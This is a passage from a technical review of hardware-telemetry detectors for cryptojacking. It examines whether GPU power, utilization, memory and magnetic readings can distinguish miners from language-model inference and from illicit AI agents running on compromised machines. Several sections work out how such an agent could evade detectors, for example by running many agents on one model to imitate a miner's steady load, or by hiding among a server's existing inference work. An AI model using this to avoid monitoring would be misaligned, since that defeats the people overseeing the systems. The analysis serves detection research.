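Fast sampling can also slow the machine. When Huang and colleagues collected all their metrics every 0.1 seconds, a 29-second inference run took 4.8% longer. Sampling once a second added 1.3%.

Nvidia's driver also keeps a running total of the energy a card has used, which Vellaisamy and colleagues preferred to the power readings. Subtracting one total from the next gives the energy used in between, including any bursts too short for the power readings to show. A defender who polls once a minute could use it to get a reliable average, but not to see how the load varied within that minute.

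### Batch size, prompt length and model size

In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models of 1 to 405 billion weights on servers with four H100s each. As they raised the batch size from 32 requests to 256, utilization of most GPUs rose from under 50% to nearly 100%. Beyond 256, power stayed roughly constant. Few intruders would run batches that large, since the RTX 3090 in the earlier example can fit only about seven agents with texts of 8,192 tokens.

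Many results in this field are in joules per token, which a power reading does not measure directly. Power is the energy per token multiplied by tokens per second. A small model uses less energy per token but produces tokens faster, so these effects partly cancel. On the A40 with 24 simultaneous requests, Mistral-7B used about 8.3 joules per token and Llama-3.2-1B about 2.0. Averaged over all the loads that Prithula and Khan tested, Mistral-7B drew only 25% more power.

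Power draw alone is a poor guide to a model's size, because slower token generation can offset higher energy use per token. This offset was even stronger in the measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues. Energy per token ranged from 0.19 joules in their most efficient decode setting to 84.8 in their least efficient, a 447-fold difference, but power rose only from 181 to 516 watts. Niu and colleagues found that energy per token rose 7.3 times as models grew from 1 to 70 billion weights. They describe this as faster than proportional growth, but it is slower, because the number of weights grew 70 times.

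Prompt length has little effect on a slow meter's readings until prompts become very long. Wang and colleagues fixed the output at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 tokens to 2,048, and the energy above idle stayed within 2% of 440 joules. Niu and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model's energy per token roughly tripled as prompts grew to as many as 10,000 tokens.

Once a prompt is long enough, lengthening it further extends the period of high power without raising its level. Ruf and Detyniecki tested models of 7 and 8 billion weights on an A100 and found that power levelled off at about 280–310 watts once prompts passed 16,384 tokens. With a standard, unoptimised program, Llama-3.1-8B took 25.5 seconds to process 112,000 tokens and used 7,600 joules, an average of 298 watts. A power monitor would record a constant heavy load during that time, much like a cryptominer's.

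### When the CPU becomes the bottleneck

The A40 study is useful for a defender who monitors only the host CPU. Prithula and Khan ran three models under two serving programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference. Their test client kept between 1 and 24 requests in progress, replacing each one as soon as it finished. The averages below cover both programs and all loads but exclude moments when GPU utilization was 1% or less.

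| Model on the A40 | GPU utilization | GPU power | GPU temperature | CPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 252 W | 66.7 °C | 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.3% | 247 W | 66.0 °C | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.8% | 197 W | 57.0 °C | 18.9% |

The smallest model put the least load on the GPU and the most on the CPU. Its requests finish quickly, so the serving program has to schedule, batch and queue new work more often. Prithula and Khan conclude that when a model with under about five billion weights handles many simultaneous requests, the CPU becomes the bottleneck and the GPU waits for it.

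Total CPU utilization rose by less than three percentage points and stayed under a fifth of capacity, far too low to trigger an alarm designed to catch a miner that occupies most of the cores. The CPU can still be the bottleneck if the scheduling work is concentrated on one or two cores, because one full core adds little to a total taken over many. Huang and colleagues recorded 99% CPU use for their inference program with a Linux tool that normally counts one fully used core as 100%. A defender who checks each core separately might therefore find one constantly busy core alongside a busy GPU. RandomX mining would instead load as many cores as the cache can support.

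The study's trends with load deserve less weight than its averages. As the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 24, the GPU cooled from 67.4 to 56.8 °C, and the median reply time for the 8-billion-weight model under vLLM fell from 361 seconds to 15, although individual replies normally slow down when users share a card. The reply times may include queueing time, in which case the one-request setting does not represent a single ordinary user.

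### Memory that stays full

Prithula and Khan started vLLM with the option "gpu-memory-utilization" set to 0.9. The option sets how much memory vLLM reserves at startup, not how actively that memory is used. Here it reserves up to 90% of the card's VRAM, or about 43 GB on an A40. The weights of Llama-3.2-1B take about 2.5 GB, but under this setting the model would occupy about as much memory as one eight times its size.

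The study reports only about 5 GB of allocated VRAM for each model. That cannot be the total, because the weights of Llama-3.1-8B alone take 16 GB at 16-bit precision. The startup setting is therefore better evidence of what a defender would see.

The reservation lasts as long as the program runs, whether or not anyone is using the model. An idle program also keeps the card's power above its level after the program ends, though well below its level during work. Lei and colleagues recorded a job on an L40S, another data-centre card, that paused for about ten seconds at a time. The card drew around 110 watts during the pauses and dropped to about 35 only when the program ended. In a separate test, they lengthened the pause to 2,048 seconds, or about 34 minutes, and neither power nor clock speed fell.

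A rarely used vLLM server would therefore keep VRAM use steady and nearly full, while its power draw would stay somewhat above the normal idle level, with occasional bursts. A miner's memory use would probably be steady too, but its power draw would stay near the working level. Nearly full memory with near-idle power suggests a model that is loaded but idle. Some miners pause while the owner is at the keyboard, so a defender should also check whether the quiet periods match the times when the owner uses the machine.

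### How long agents leave the GPU waiting

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (*Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, 2026) measured agents whose models ran on the experimenters' own GPUs. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, to open models of 27 and 31 billion weights on two H100s and gave it five sets of tasks. Tools, the commands and searches that an agent runs between model requests, took up to 28.7% of the time. The share was highest in general research tasks, where the agent waited for web pages.

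vLLM found 84.6–99.5% of the input tokens already in the KV cache, so there was little new text to read at each step, and decode took 91.0–98.6% of the model's working time. Such an agent should produce long stretches of memory-bound work with only brief peaks of arithmetic.

That pattern depends on having enough VRAM to keep the cache. On a set of software-engineering tasks, the agents' texts averaged 69,000 to 80,000 tokens, but an RTX 3090 holding Llama-3-8B at 16 bits can cache only about 61,000 tokens. If the software discards part of the cache, the GPU must process that text again, which adds periods of high power draw. The same agent could therefore be more conspicuous on a modest stolen card than on a data-centre one.

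Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*AgentCgroup*, 2026) used a desktop computer, which is closer to what an intruder might find. They ran Claude Code with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU through 111 software tasks, which lasted 10.8 minutes on average. Running tools took 34.9% of the time, excluding the time needed to start each test environment. Across all 144 runs, including some that used a commercial model, the share ranged from zero to 86%. Shell commands typically took four to six seconds, while reading or editing a file took less than half a second.

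Other measurements of coding agents fall in much the same range. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that local tools took 39% of the time in coding tasks, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13–48% across several agents and task sets. The earlier worked example had the GPU busy for 36% of each step, which assumed longer waits than most of these agents had.

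Machine-learning tasks are an exception. On one set of them, *IdleSpec* (2026) found that tools ran for more than 12.5 times as long as the model did, which would leave the model active for less than 8% of the time. But many of those tools train other models and may use a GPU, so the GPU can be busy while the language model is idle. Within a single task, some of the model's idle periods were shorter than one model step and others were more than ten times as long. The long ones made up most of the idle time.

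When an agent runs on a faster GPU, the GPU is idle for a larger share of the time, because model inference takes less time while tool calls take just as long. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), model inference took about 88% of the total time for one tool-using workload on an RTX Pro 6000 and 77% on a system with a faster H200. An agent's GPU use may therefore look steadier on a slow card than on a fast one.

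Tool calls also load the CPU. *AgentLens* (2026) divided the processor time of each tool call by its duration and found that, in most of the agent frameworks tested, the typical call kept more than one core busy. The average load over a whole task can still be small. The local-model agents that Zheng and colleagues tested used 7.6% of a single core on average, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how much CPU load came from running the model. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, which used remote models, reports average CPU use of 22% for coding and 86% for an agent that searched a local document collection.

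RAM use changed even more abruptly. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent software used about 185 MB as a baseline. Tool calls raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and in the worst case to 4 GB, in peaks lasting one or two seconds. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions, so a defender can't expect an agent to follow a fixed timing pattern.

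These agents were mostly fixing software or answering questions, and nobody has shown that an intruding agent would divide its time the same way. An agent waiting for a victim to log in, for example, could leave the GPU idle for much longer.

### One agent compared with a busy server

The load on a shared server can be less steady than the load from a single agent. Lei and colleagues replayed five public records of requests to commercial AI services, using a 13-billion-parameter model under vLLM on L40S cards. The cards were idle for 14% of the time in one record of chat traffic and 76% in a record of coding requests. The median gap between requests to a given GPU was about four to eight seconds, depending on the record. Idle time also depended on the length of the replies, because long reasoning replies filled much of the time between requests, while short coding replies left the card idle.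 Yuan and colleagues tested agents that waited on tools for at most 28.7% of the time, so by this measure those agents would keep a GPU busier than the coding service did.

A failing agent can also generate a long run of requests. In the same study by Yuan and colleagues, one model with its reasoning mode off attempted 2,757 file edits on a set of data-analysis tasks, and 95.4% of the attempts failed. It averaged 109 rounds of tool use per task, compared with 18 when reasoning was on, and reached 786 in one case. An agent stuck in such a loop would keep sending work to the GPU after it had stopped making progress.

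A server's load is steadiest when another request is always waiting. Prithula and Khan tested the A40 under this condition, and it averaged about 95% utilization and 250 watts with the two larger models. An intruder could produce a similarly steady load by having enough agents share one model. A defender would then have to rely on memory-bandwidth and tensor-core readings, or on a classifier trained on several readings at once.

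## Tests of detectors built to find miners

The belief that miners are easy to recognise rests mainly on controlled tests published between 2019 and 2024. Researchers recorded miners and some harmless programs, built a detector from part of the recordings, and tried it on the rest or on further programs. The detection rate is the share of mining recordings the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless recordings it flags. Both rates depend on which harmless programs the researchers chose, and most chose them before people commonly ran language models on their own machines.

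### Event counts on the CPU

Gangwal and colleagues relied on the fact that a miner repeats one core algorithm. Each algorithm triggers some processor events, such as cache misses or wrongly predicted branches, more often than others, and repetition turns this bias into a recognisable pattern. An intruder can't swap the algorithm, because the network would reject the results. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that changing it would require revising the blockchain's rules, whereas changing how a miner communicates with its pool is much easier. Running unrelated calculations alongside the miner might blur the pattern, but they would take processor time away from hashing, reducing the intruder's income.

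In a 2019 test, Gangwal and colleagues mined 11 coins, including Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero, on the CPUs of two Intel laptops. They compared the miners with 11 medium to heavy tasks, among them video encoding, 3D rendering, a Skype call, a Netflix film, a game and a stress test. One task was a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. In each recording, they monitored one program for 30 seconds and counted 28 kinds of event ten times a second.

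The best classifier made no mistakes on one laptop and was 99.9% accurate on the other, with almost no false alarms. Five-second recordings worked nearly as well. The classifier also recognised Bitcoin miners written by other developers, with at least 99.7% accuracy. But a pattern learned on one processor model did not work on the other, so a defender would need new recordings for each model.

These scores may be high partly because the miners were easy to tell apart from the harmless programs. Gangwal and colleagues summarised each recording in 336 statistics, and the classifier still did well with only the least informative 40% of them. They took this as support for their choice of statistics. It also suggests that the two groups of programs differed in so many ways that almost any measurement would have separated them.

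The Monero result predates RandomX, which runs eight randomly generated programs for each hash. But a machine computing 4,000 hashes a second would run 3,200 of these programs in a tenth of a second, so the counts would probably still average out to a steady pattern.

### GPU readings added to CPU counts

Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth (2023), in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs*, detected CPU mining with 96% accuracy from a few events that an ordinary processor can count at the same time. The method failed when the mining ran on the GPU. After adding GPU readings, they detected GPU miners with 99.86% accuracy and a negligible effect on the machine's speed.

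*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) lists the added readings as fan speed, temperature, power, GPU utilization and memory utilization. Tanana objects that fan speed and temperature largely duplicate each other, and that temperature also depends on the room, the card and the thermal paste. Any long, heavy job raises all five readings, and Prithula and Khan's A40 would probably score high on each while serving a language model. The abstract of the study by Pott and colleagues names no harmless programs and gives no separate false-alarm rate, so the 99.86% doesn't show much about how the detector would treat a language model.

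### The magnetic field of the power cable

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) monitored the GPU from outside the computer. The current that feeds a mining GPU can reach 30 amperes, and the magnetic field around the power cable varies with it. A sensor costing about three dollars, fixed to the computer's case, records the field 38,400 times a second and sends the signal to a small separate computer. An intruder who controls the victim's machine can't alter these readings. Xiao told *Communications of the ACM* that the team first considered measuring the power directly, but that would have meant cutting wires.

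A GPU miner has far more hashes to compute than the card can hold at once, so the card works through them in batches of threads. Xiao and colleagues found one magnetic peak for each batch, which gives:

peaks per second = hash rate ÷ threads in a batch

The number of registers limits the size of a batch, which is the number of threads the card can run at once. A GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card from 2017, has 28 streaming multiprocessors with about 65,500 registers each, and an Ethash thread needs about 80. Threads run in groups of 32, so each multiprocessor holds 800 threads and the card holds 22,400. At 33 million hashes a second, the card's magnetic field should peak 1,473 times a second, once per batch. The defender doesn't know which coin an intruder will mine, so on this card the detector looks for a strong peak anywhere between 827 and 1,628 Hz. The driver's power readings are much too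 slow to show this peak.

Xiao and colleagues tested a detector on 14 consumer graphics cards, 12 from NVIDIA and two from AMD. They compared an Ethash miner with 80 harmless tasks, including games, physics simulations, cryptography and 13 deep-learning training tasks. Only ten of the 80 ran on the AMD cards. The detector used one second of signal and caught 98.6% of the mining recordings on average and 92.1% on the worst card. The false-alarm rate averaged 0.31% and was at most 0.69% on any card. A sensor that classified every second separately would still raise about 270 false alarms in a day of harmless work, so a practical version would have to wait for several detections in a row before raising an alarm.

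On the GTX 1080 Ti, the detector also caught at least 98% of recordings from five mining programs and six coins, most of which were not in its training data. When it was trained only on the GTX 1080 Ti, however, it caught 83.3% of mining on the other 13 card models and only 49% on the RTX 3070.

The owner's legitimate work can also hide a miner. When a demanding game or graphics benchmark ran on the same GPU and cut the miner's hash rate by more than 79%, detection fell below 50%. AI work that already fills a server's GPUs might hide a miner in a similar way, though the miner would then earn little.

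### How little the load varies

Tanana's 2024 detector uses readings from nvidia-smi and needs no extra hardware. Its most distinctive feature is the standard deviation of GPU utilization, which measures how much the load varies. Tanana ran three configurations of XMRig, a mining program popular with cryptojackers, on a Windows 11 computer with a 12 GB RTX 3060. The harmless programs used for comparison were the 3D graphics program Blender, the game Elden Ring, and FurMark, a benchmark that keeps a graphics card fully loaded.

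The miners used 92% of the GPU's time on average, with a deviation below 3.1. Blender and Elden Ring had deviations of at least 4.7. FurMark was as steady as the miners, and only the memory readings distinguished it from them.

The miners filled at least 96% of the GPU's memory, far more than the 5 GB predicted for Ethash. Tanana doesn't name the algorithm, but RandomX's scratchpads could fill that memory if the miner ran thousands of threads. Tanana attributes the readings to individual programs, but the memory figures may cover the whole card because of nvidia-smi's limits on Windows.

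Tanana turned these differences into a short series of yes-or-no rules and tested them on ten more XMRig configurations and five more harmless programs. The rules caught eight of the ten miners. The two they missed varied their load between 60% and 90%, a form of self-throttling that also reduces a miner's revenue. One harmless program, the benchmark PassMark, set off a false alarm. That is a false-alarm rate of 20%, but with only five programs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

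### Why repetition gives miners away

High load was a poor sign of mining in both GPU tests whose reports describe the harmless programs. In the magnetic test, 36 of the 80 harmless tasks kept the GPU more than 99% busy, and Tanana found that graphics programs could load the card as heavily as a miner. Miners stood out because each second of mining closely resembles the next, which explains why five seconds of CPU counts were enough for Gangwal and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues used the similarity between short stretches of the magnetic signal as one of their detector's three features.

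Low variance is plausibly the strongest single feature, but the evidence is thin. Only Tanana's test used variation in GPU load as a separate rule, and two benchmarks were as steady as the miners.

An agent working alone would look very different. In the earlier example, a single agent kept the GPU busy for 36% of the time. If utilization reads 100% during that time and 0% otherwise, its standard deviation in percentage points is:

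100 × √(0.36 × 0.64) = 48

Averaging within each reading would lower the figure somewhat, but it would still be far above the miners' 3.1. A detector of steady load would therefore miss this agent. If five such agents shared the model and worked independently, the deviation would be about 31. With twenty agents, on a card with enough memory for all of them, it would fall to about 1, well within the miners' range.

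A memory setting might then determine whether Tanana's rules would flag the model. vLLM reserves a fixed amount of memory, so its memory use is as constant as a miner's. At the 90% setting used on the A40, memory use would probably stay below 96%, a level that all of Tanana's miners exceeded, but a higher setting could take it past that level.

### What the miners were compared with

The four tests included little AI work, and none is known to have included a language model.

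| Test | Signal | AI work among the harmless programs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangwal and colleagues, 2019 | CPU event counts | One random forest, no neural network | 99.9–100% accuracy | Almost none |
| Pott and colleagues, 2023 | CPU counts and GPU readings | Not stated in the abstract | 99.86% for GPU miners | Not stated in the abstract |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | Magnetic field of the GPU's power cable | 13 deep-learning training tasks | 98.6% on average | 0.69% at most |
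| Tanana, 2024 | Variation in GPU load, and memory | None | 8 of 10 configurations | 1 of 5 programs |

A random forest is a poor substitute for a language model in these tests, because it mostly compares numbers and follows branches, while a language model multiplies large matrices. The 13 training tasks are more relevant, and they are evidence that a miner can be distinguished on a machine that trains neural networks. But training usually processes many examples together, which makes it much more compute-bound than decode.

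Decode also weakens one of the arguments behind the magnetic detector. Xiao and colleagues removed first the arithmetic and then the memory reads from Ethash, and the magnetic peak disappeared each time. They concluded that harmless programs were unlikely to produce such a peak, because only mining combined repeated calculation with a memory bottleneck. Decode also combines the two, because it runs through the same layers for every token while waiting for memory.

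A language model could plausibly produce a magnetic signal in the range where the detector looks for mining. The detector's search ranges for its 14 cards ran from 536 to 2,604 Hz. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so at 46 tokens a second, its maximum speed on an RTX 3090 with a long text, it would complete 1,472 layers a second. The Ethash peak on the GTX 1080 Ti was predicted at 1,473 Hz. These figures come from different cards and their match is a coincidence, and a layer may not leave a magnetic peak at all.

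A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for one program. If one of the 80 tasks had caused all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.31% would mean that this task set off the alarm about a quarter of the time. The owner of a server that runs one language model all day therefore needs the rate for that model. Jay Abbott, a security specialist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, asked for false-alarm figures on work that resembles mining, such as hash cracking and rendering. Xiao and colleagues included cryptography and graphics tasks, but they reported false alarms by card, not by task.

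The tests by Gangwal and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues had another gap. Both included unfamiliar miners, but the harmless programs in the final test had also appeared in training. A classifier whose training data included no language models still has to label one as mining or harmless, and its record on familiar programs doesn't reliably predict which label it will assign. Labeling a language model as mining would cause constant false alarms on an AI server, while labeling it harmless would let an illicit agent go undetected on a victim's machine.

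In these tests, miners stand out among games, films, rendering and, in one case, neural-network training. It remains open whether they also stand out on a server that runs language models. Tanana likewise leaves detecting a miner beside an AI training job to future work.

### Attempts to fill the gap

NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models* describes an example classifier that separates mining and other GPU malware from ordinary work such as machine-learning training. *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example*, which includes a sample run of this classifier from June 2022, warns that detection can be difficult because "mining workloads appear similar to other valid workloads". It reports no detection or false-alarm rate.

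The example classifies each moment separately, so it can't use the steadiness that identified miners in the other tests. Of the 18 values it takes in the sample run, nine are temperature limits and clock settings, which depend more on the card than on its current work. If the miners and the harmless programs in the training data ran on different cards, the classifier could have learned to recognise the card.

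Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*, also use the magnetic signal, but their detector, MagInspector, learns only from legitimate programs. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce the signals it was trained on and reproduces unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error points to a program that doesn't belong. In tests on four generations of NVIDIA cards and two of AMD cards, Cao and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 25.5% and 17.8% on miners whose signals change.

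This approach could in principle detect an illicit agent as well as a miner. On an office computer or a rendering machine, a language model would be unfamiliar and might trigger an alarm, but so might any new program the owner installed. On a server that already runs language models, the detector's baseline would already include inference, so an illicit agent would be much harder to distinguish from the owner's work, though a miner might still stand out.

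In the most recent attempt, *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) ran training, inference and mining in simplified form on a single L40S card, taking driver readings ten times a second for up to five minutes per workload. They report that the workloads form separate groups when plotted by power, utilization, clock speed and PCIe traffic. They give no detection or false-alarm rate for a classifier.

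The inference workload in this test was a two-layer network, far smaller than any language model, with a 40-millisecond pause between batches. The "proxy miner" ran the training workload's matrix-multiplication code with different scheduling and computed no hashes. It drew 87 watts, a quarter of the training workload's power, at 0% utilization and a high clock speed. Benda and colleagues interpret this as a sign of mining hidden from the utilization counter. But Tanana's miners kept the GPU busy, and the proxy miner's readings look more like those of a program that has the GPU open but gives it no work, as in the tests by Vadari and by Lei and colleagues.

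Inference also registered 0% utilization, so it differed most clearly from the proxy miner in PCIe traffic, at 627 kilobytes a second compared with the miner's 41. Both figures are tiny for a link that can carry gigabytes a second, and a real miner or language model could easily produce different ones. Other researchers have moved away from hardware readings. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, tracks the requests a program makes to the operating system. A fair comparison of hardware readings needs real AI workloads, which are the subject of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

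## Experiments that compare mining with AI workloads

Few researchers have recorded mining and AI programs in the same study, and most of those who did were trying to answer another question. Rahman and Tajdari, who made the largest set of recordings, work on compute governance, the study of how to check what AI developers use their chips for. They wanted to know whether a regulator or cloud provider could recognise AI training from the driver's readings alone, so they also needed recordings of other workloads, which included miners and language models.

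### Training against everything else

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 GB of VRAM to the B200, a data-centre card with 192 GB. The language models ranged from TinyLlama, with about one billion weights, to DeepSeek-V3 and R1, with 671 billion.

| Kind of run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 |
| Training, disguised as something else | 421 |
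| Language-model inference | 264 |
| Other inference, such as images and speech | 88 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

They calculated 166 statistics from each 30-second stretch of their nine driver readings. Most are simple summaries, such as averages and spreads. Others measure how closely power, utilization and memory use resemble their values 1 to 20 seconds earlier, how fast memory use grows, and how often the card switches between busy and idle. A random forest then labelled each stretch as training or not training. It labelled 98.21% of stretches correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those without training. Five-second stretches worked almost as well.

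Both figures measure how well the classifier separated training from other workloads. Mining and inference both count as other workloads, so failing to tell them apart wouldn't worsen either figure. The false-positive rate also doesn't show how often the classifier mistook mining for training, because miners made up only 36 of the 537 runs without training, or 6.7%. If every run had supplied the same number of stretches, the classifier could have mistaken nearly half of the mining for training, made no other false alarms, and still had a false-positive rate of 3.06%.

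The 98.21% figure also covers almost the whole collection, including disguised runs. On undisguised programs alone, the classifier averaged 97.6% when Rahman and Tajdari excluded each tested program from its training data. This is a harder test than those used for the 2019 and 2023 miner detectors, whose harmless test programs had all appeared in training. Disguised AI training was harder to recognise at first, but the classifier improved as other disguises were added to its training data.

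An appendix describes a two-step version of the classifier that comes closer to the comparison needed here. The first step separates machine learning, including language models, from mining, rendering, scientific programs and idle cards. The second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari write that the first step relies heavily on peak memory use, sustained tensor-core use and power draw, but they give no score for it. None of their nine readings measures tensor-core use, so the classifier presumably infers it from the others. They say that AI programs can be distinguished from mining and rendering, but give no separate figure or any readings for the two groups. They have published the source code for every workload, so another laboratory could repeat the runs, but the code doesn't include the readings.

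The study helps address the miner detectors' frequent failures on hardware they weren't trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it scored at least 99.4%. Training on a single consumer card and testing on a data-centre card often gave less than 50%, worse than guessing. A detector for miners or illicit agents would probably need recordings from a similar range of cards.

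They also checked whether arithmetic intensity alone could identify training. On an H100, 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they tried fell within the training range. Prefill in GPT-2, an early language model, matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed memory-bound. They included no miner in this test, but a Pearl miner should also be compute-bound, so intensity alone is unlikely to distinguish it from a model processing a long prompt. Telling them apart would also require the workload's pattern over time.

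Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test a language model serving many users at once. That is when inference should look most like mining, because a busy shared server produces a constant load, unlike a single agent. All nine readings also come from the GPU, so a Monero miner running on the CPU would leave them almost unchanged.

A wall meter could help with the CPU miner. For 13 undisguised workloads on a desktop computer, mining among them, Rahman and Tajdari found:

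wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power + 76 watts

The typical error was 38 watts. A CPU miner should push wall power above this line while the GPU's own reading stays low. A language model running on the CPU would do the same, so the two readings would show that the CPU was doing the work, but not whether it was mining or running a model.

### Illicit jobs on supercomputers

An earlier project did test how well a classifier could identify miners. In *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (2019), Zou, Li and colleagues from Clemson University and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, looked for unauthorised programs on supercomputers. Login checks on these machines don't stop someone with a valid account from starting a miner. The classifier was more than 95% accurate on four generations of GPU.

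The follow-up, *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2020), describes a classifier that separates authorised from unauthorised programs. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. According to the paper's slides, the 83 authorised programs came mostly from standard collections of scientific benchmarks, and the 17 unauthorised ones came from public code sites and included miners and password crackers. The network learned to classify them from records of power, utilization, memory occupancy and memory-bandwidth use, along with a log of calls to the GPU driver.

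A classifier that labelled every program authorised would be 83% accurate if each program counted equally, so 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The unauthorised class includes both miners and password crackers. Both spend most of their time hashing, so the classifier may be detecting hashing in general rather than mining specifically.

The approach depended on supercomputers running a fairly small set of programs with recognisable patterns of activity, none of them language models. According to PNNL (2020), the clues the network used included the amount of data moving from the CPU to the GPU and the power consumed by the GPU's memory. The first would be much less useful for detecting an illicit agent. A scientific program may move large amounts of data to the GPU throughout its run, but a language model, once loaded, receives little more than text, and a miner receives even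 less.

Zou and colleagues also found that nvidia-smi lost 30% of its samples on average on the cards they tested, which dated from about 2013 to 2017. The loss varied with the program and the sampling interval, and they had to add a layer to the network to fill in the gaps. Such losses would be a bigger problem for a defender trying to recognise an agent by its short bursts of activity than for one looking for a miner's constant load.

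### A real miner that works like AI

Pearl miners use the same tensor cores as language models, so a defender needs other measurements to tell the two apart. Basu measured live Pearl miners on an RTX 3090 and on an MI300X, AMD's data-centre card. GPU utilization was 95–100%, memory occupancy was 2.7–3.7 GB, and memory-bandwidth use was below 30%.

The utilization figure wouldn't help a defender, since Prithula and Khan recorded about 95% for two language models on a busy A40. The other two readings are more informative. Basu used nvidia-smi on the NVIDIA card, so the bandwidth figure probably comes from the counter that measures the share of time memory is busy. The result still holds, because memory that is busy less than 30% of the time can't move more than 30% of the data it could at full speed.

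Basu compares these readings with a profile he expected, but didn't measure, for language-model inference of 16–40 GB of VRAM, 60–80% memory-bandwidth use, and regular phases of low computation. The top of the memory range is impossible on one of his cards, the RTX 3090, which has 24 GB. The bottom is too high for many models an intruder might choose, because a model with eight billion weights stored at 4 bits takes about 4 GB, close to what the miners used. Basu acknowledges that a small model could fit within the miners' memory use.

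The expected bandwidth of 60–80% is also hard to reconcile with the kind of inference he describes. He compares Pearl's matrices, which have 131,072 rows, with large-batch serving of a language model. At that size, the model's multiplications would be compute-bound and use fairly little memory bandwidth, much like Pearl's. The expected figure better suits a model generating text for a few users.

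The comparison still holds in part. Vadari measured 14.9 GB of memory use for Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits, four to five times what the Pearl miners used. The difference in memory use is therefore based on measurements of both workloads, though on different cards, but the difference in bandwidth compares a measurement for the miner with a prediction for the model.

Measuring both memory use and memory bandwidth can identify some models that one reading alone would miss. A small compressed model may hold no more memory than the miner, but it should come close to the bandwidth limit while generating text. A mixture-of-experts model may leave much of the bandwidth unused, but it has to hold all its experts in memory. A model reading a very long prompt could resemble a Pearl miner in both arithmetic and memory traffic. But in the test by Ruf and Detyniecki, even 112,000 tokens took less than half a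 minute, whereas a miner runs for hours. A small model that constantly received long new prompts would be the hardest to distinguish from a miner.

That case is more likely on modest hardware. Basu examined 8,012 miners in one Pearl pool and used each miner's speed to estimate which card it had. About a quarter appeared to be using cards in the RTX 3060 to 3070 range, which mostly have 8 to 12 GB of VRAM. A language model must be small to fit on such a card, so its memory occupancy will be closer to a Pearl miner's than it would be on a larger card.

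Memory occupancy would also stop being useful if Pearl miners ran real inference while mining. Basu searched the text inside the most widely used mining program and found no names associated with common inference software. He notes that a developer can remove or hide such text, but the low memory readings also support the conclusion that the program does not run inference.

Basu reports no power measurements for the miners. He estimates that the whole network draws 112 megawatts across the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s, or 350 watts per card. That is exactly the card's rated limit, so he appears to have assumed the figure. No one has measured whether a Pearl miner draws noticeably more power than a language model on the same card.

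### Stand-ins on an L40S

Benda and colleagues ran their proxy miner and their small inference network on the same model of card, but neither closely resembles its namesake.

It is unclear what the proxy miner was doing. According to a table in the paper, the test program had no mining mode, and the run used the training mode with "miner" as its label. When the same multiplication code ran as training, it drew 349 watts at 99.7% utilization and heated the card to 66 °C. The proxy miner drew only 87 watts, so it can't have done the same amount of work. The clock speeds also suggest that it was nearly idle. In training, the card slowed to 1,478 MHz as it reached its 350-watt limit, while the proxy miner's clock stayed at about 2,420 MHz.

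A defender who treated high clock speed and zero utilization as signs of mining would miss real miners such as Basu's, which kept the GPU busy, and might flag a loaded model that was waiting for a request.

The inference run had a different problem. If each of the network's two layers had a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix of weights, stored at 32 bits, they would take:

2 × 2,048 × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 34 MB

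The L40S has a 48 MB cache, so the whole network could stay in it. A language model's weights are hundreds of times larger than the cache, so the test probably didn't reproduce the memory bottleneck that gives decode its workload signature.

Each workload also seems to have been recorded only once, for five minutes. At ten readings a second, that gives nearly 3,000 points per workload, which form neat clusters on a graph. Because each workload's points all come from the same run, the clusters can't show whether a second run of the same program would fall in the same place.

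The study's comparison of training with RowHammer is more useful. RowHammer is a memory attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory to disturb the data in neighbouring rows. In Benda and colleagues' test, the attack kept the GPU at 100% utilization but drew only 237 watts, because memory limited its speed. Training drew 112 watts more at nearly the same utilization. A defender who knows how much power a card draws under heavy arithmetic could therefore treat much lower power at high utilization as a sign of a memory-bound program, such as an Ethash miner or a language model in decode. Temperature would have been a poor substitute for power, since both programs reached about 65 °C.

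The study also shows how easily other people's jobs on a shared GPU can distort such readings. In earlier runs, these jobs caused supposedly idle recordings to show 99% utilization. Benda and colleagues then reserved whole GPUs for their tests, which a defender monitoring a shared machine can't do.

### Real language models without a miner

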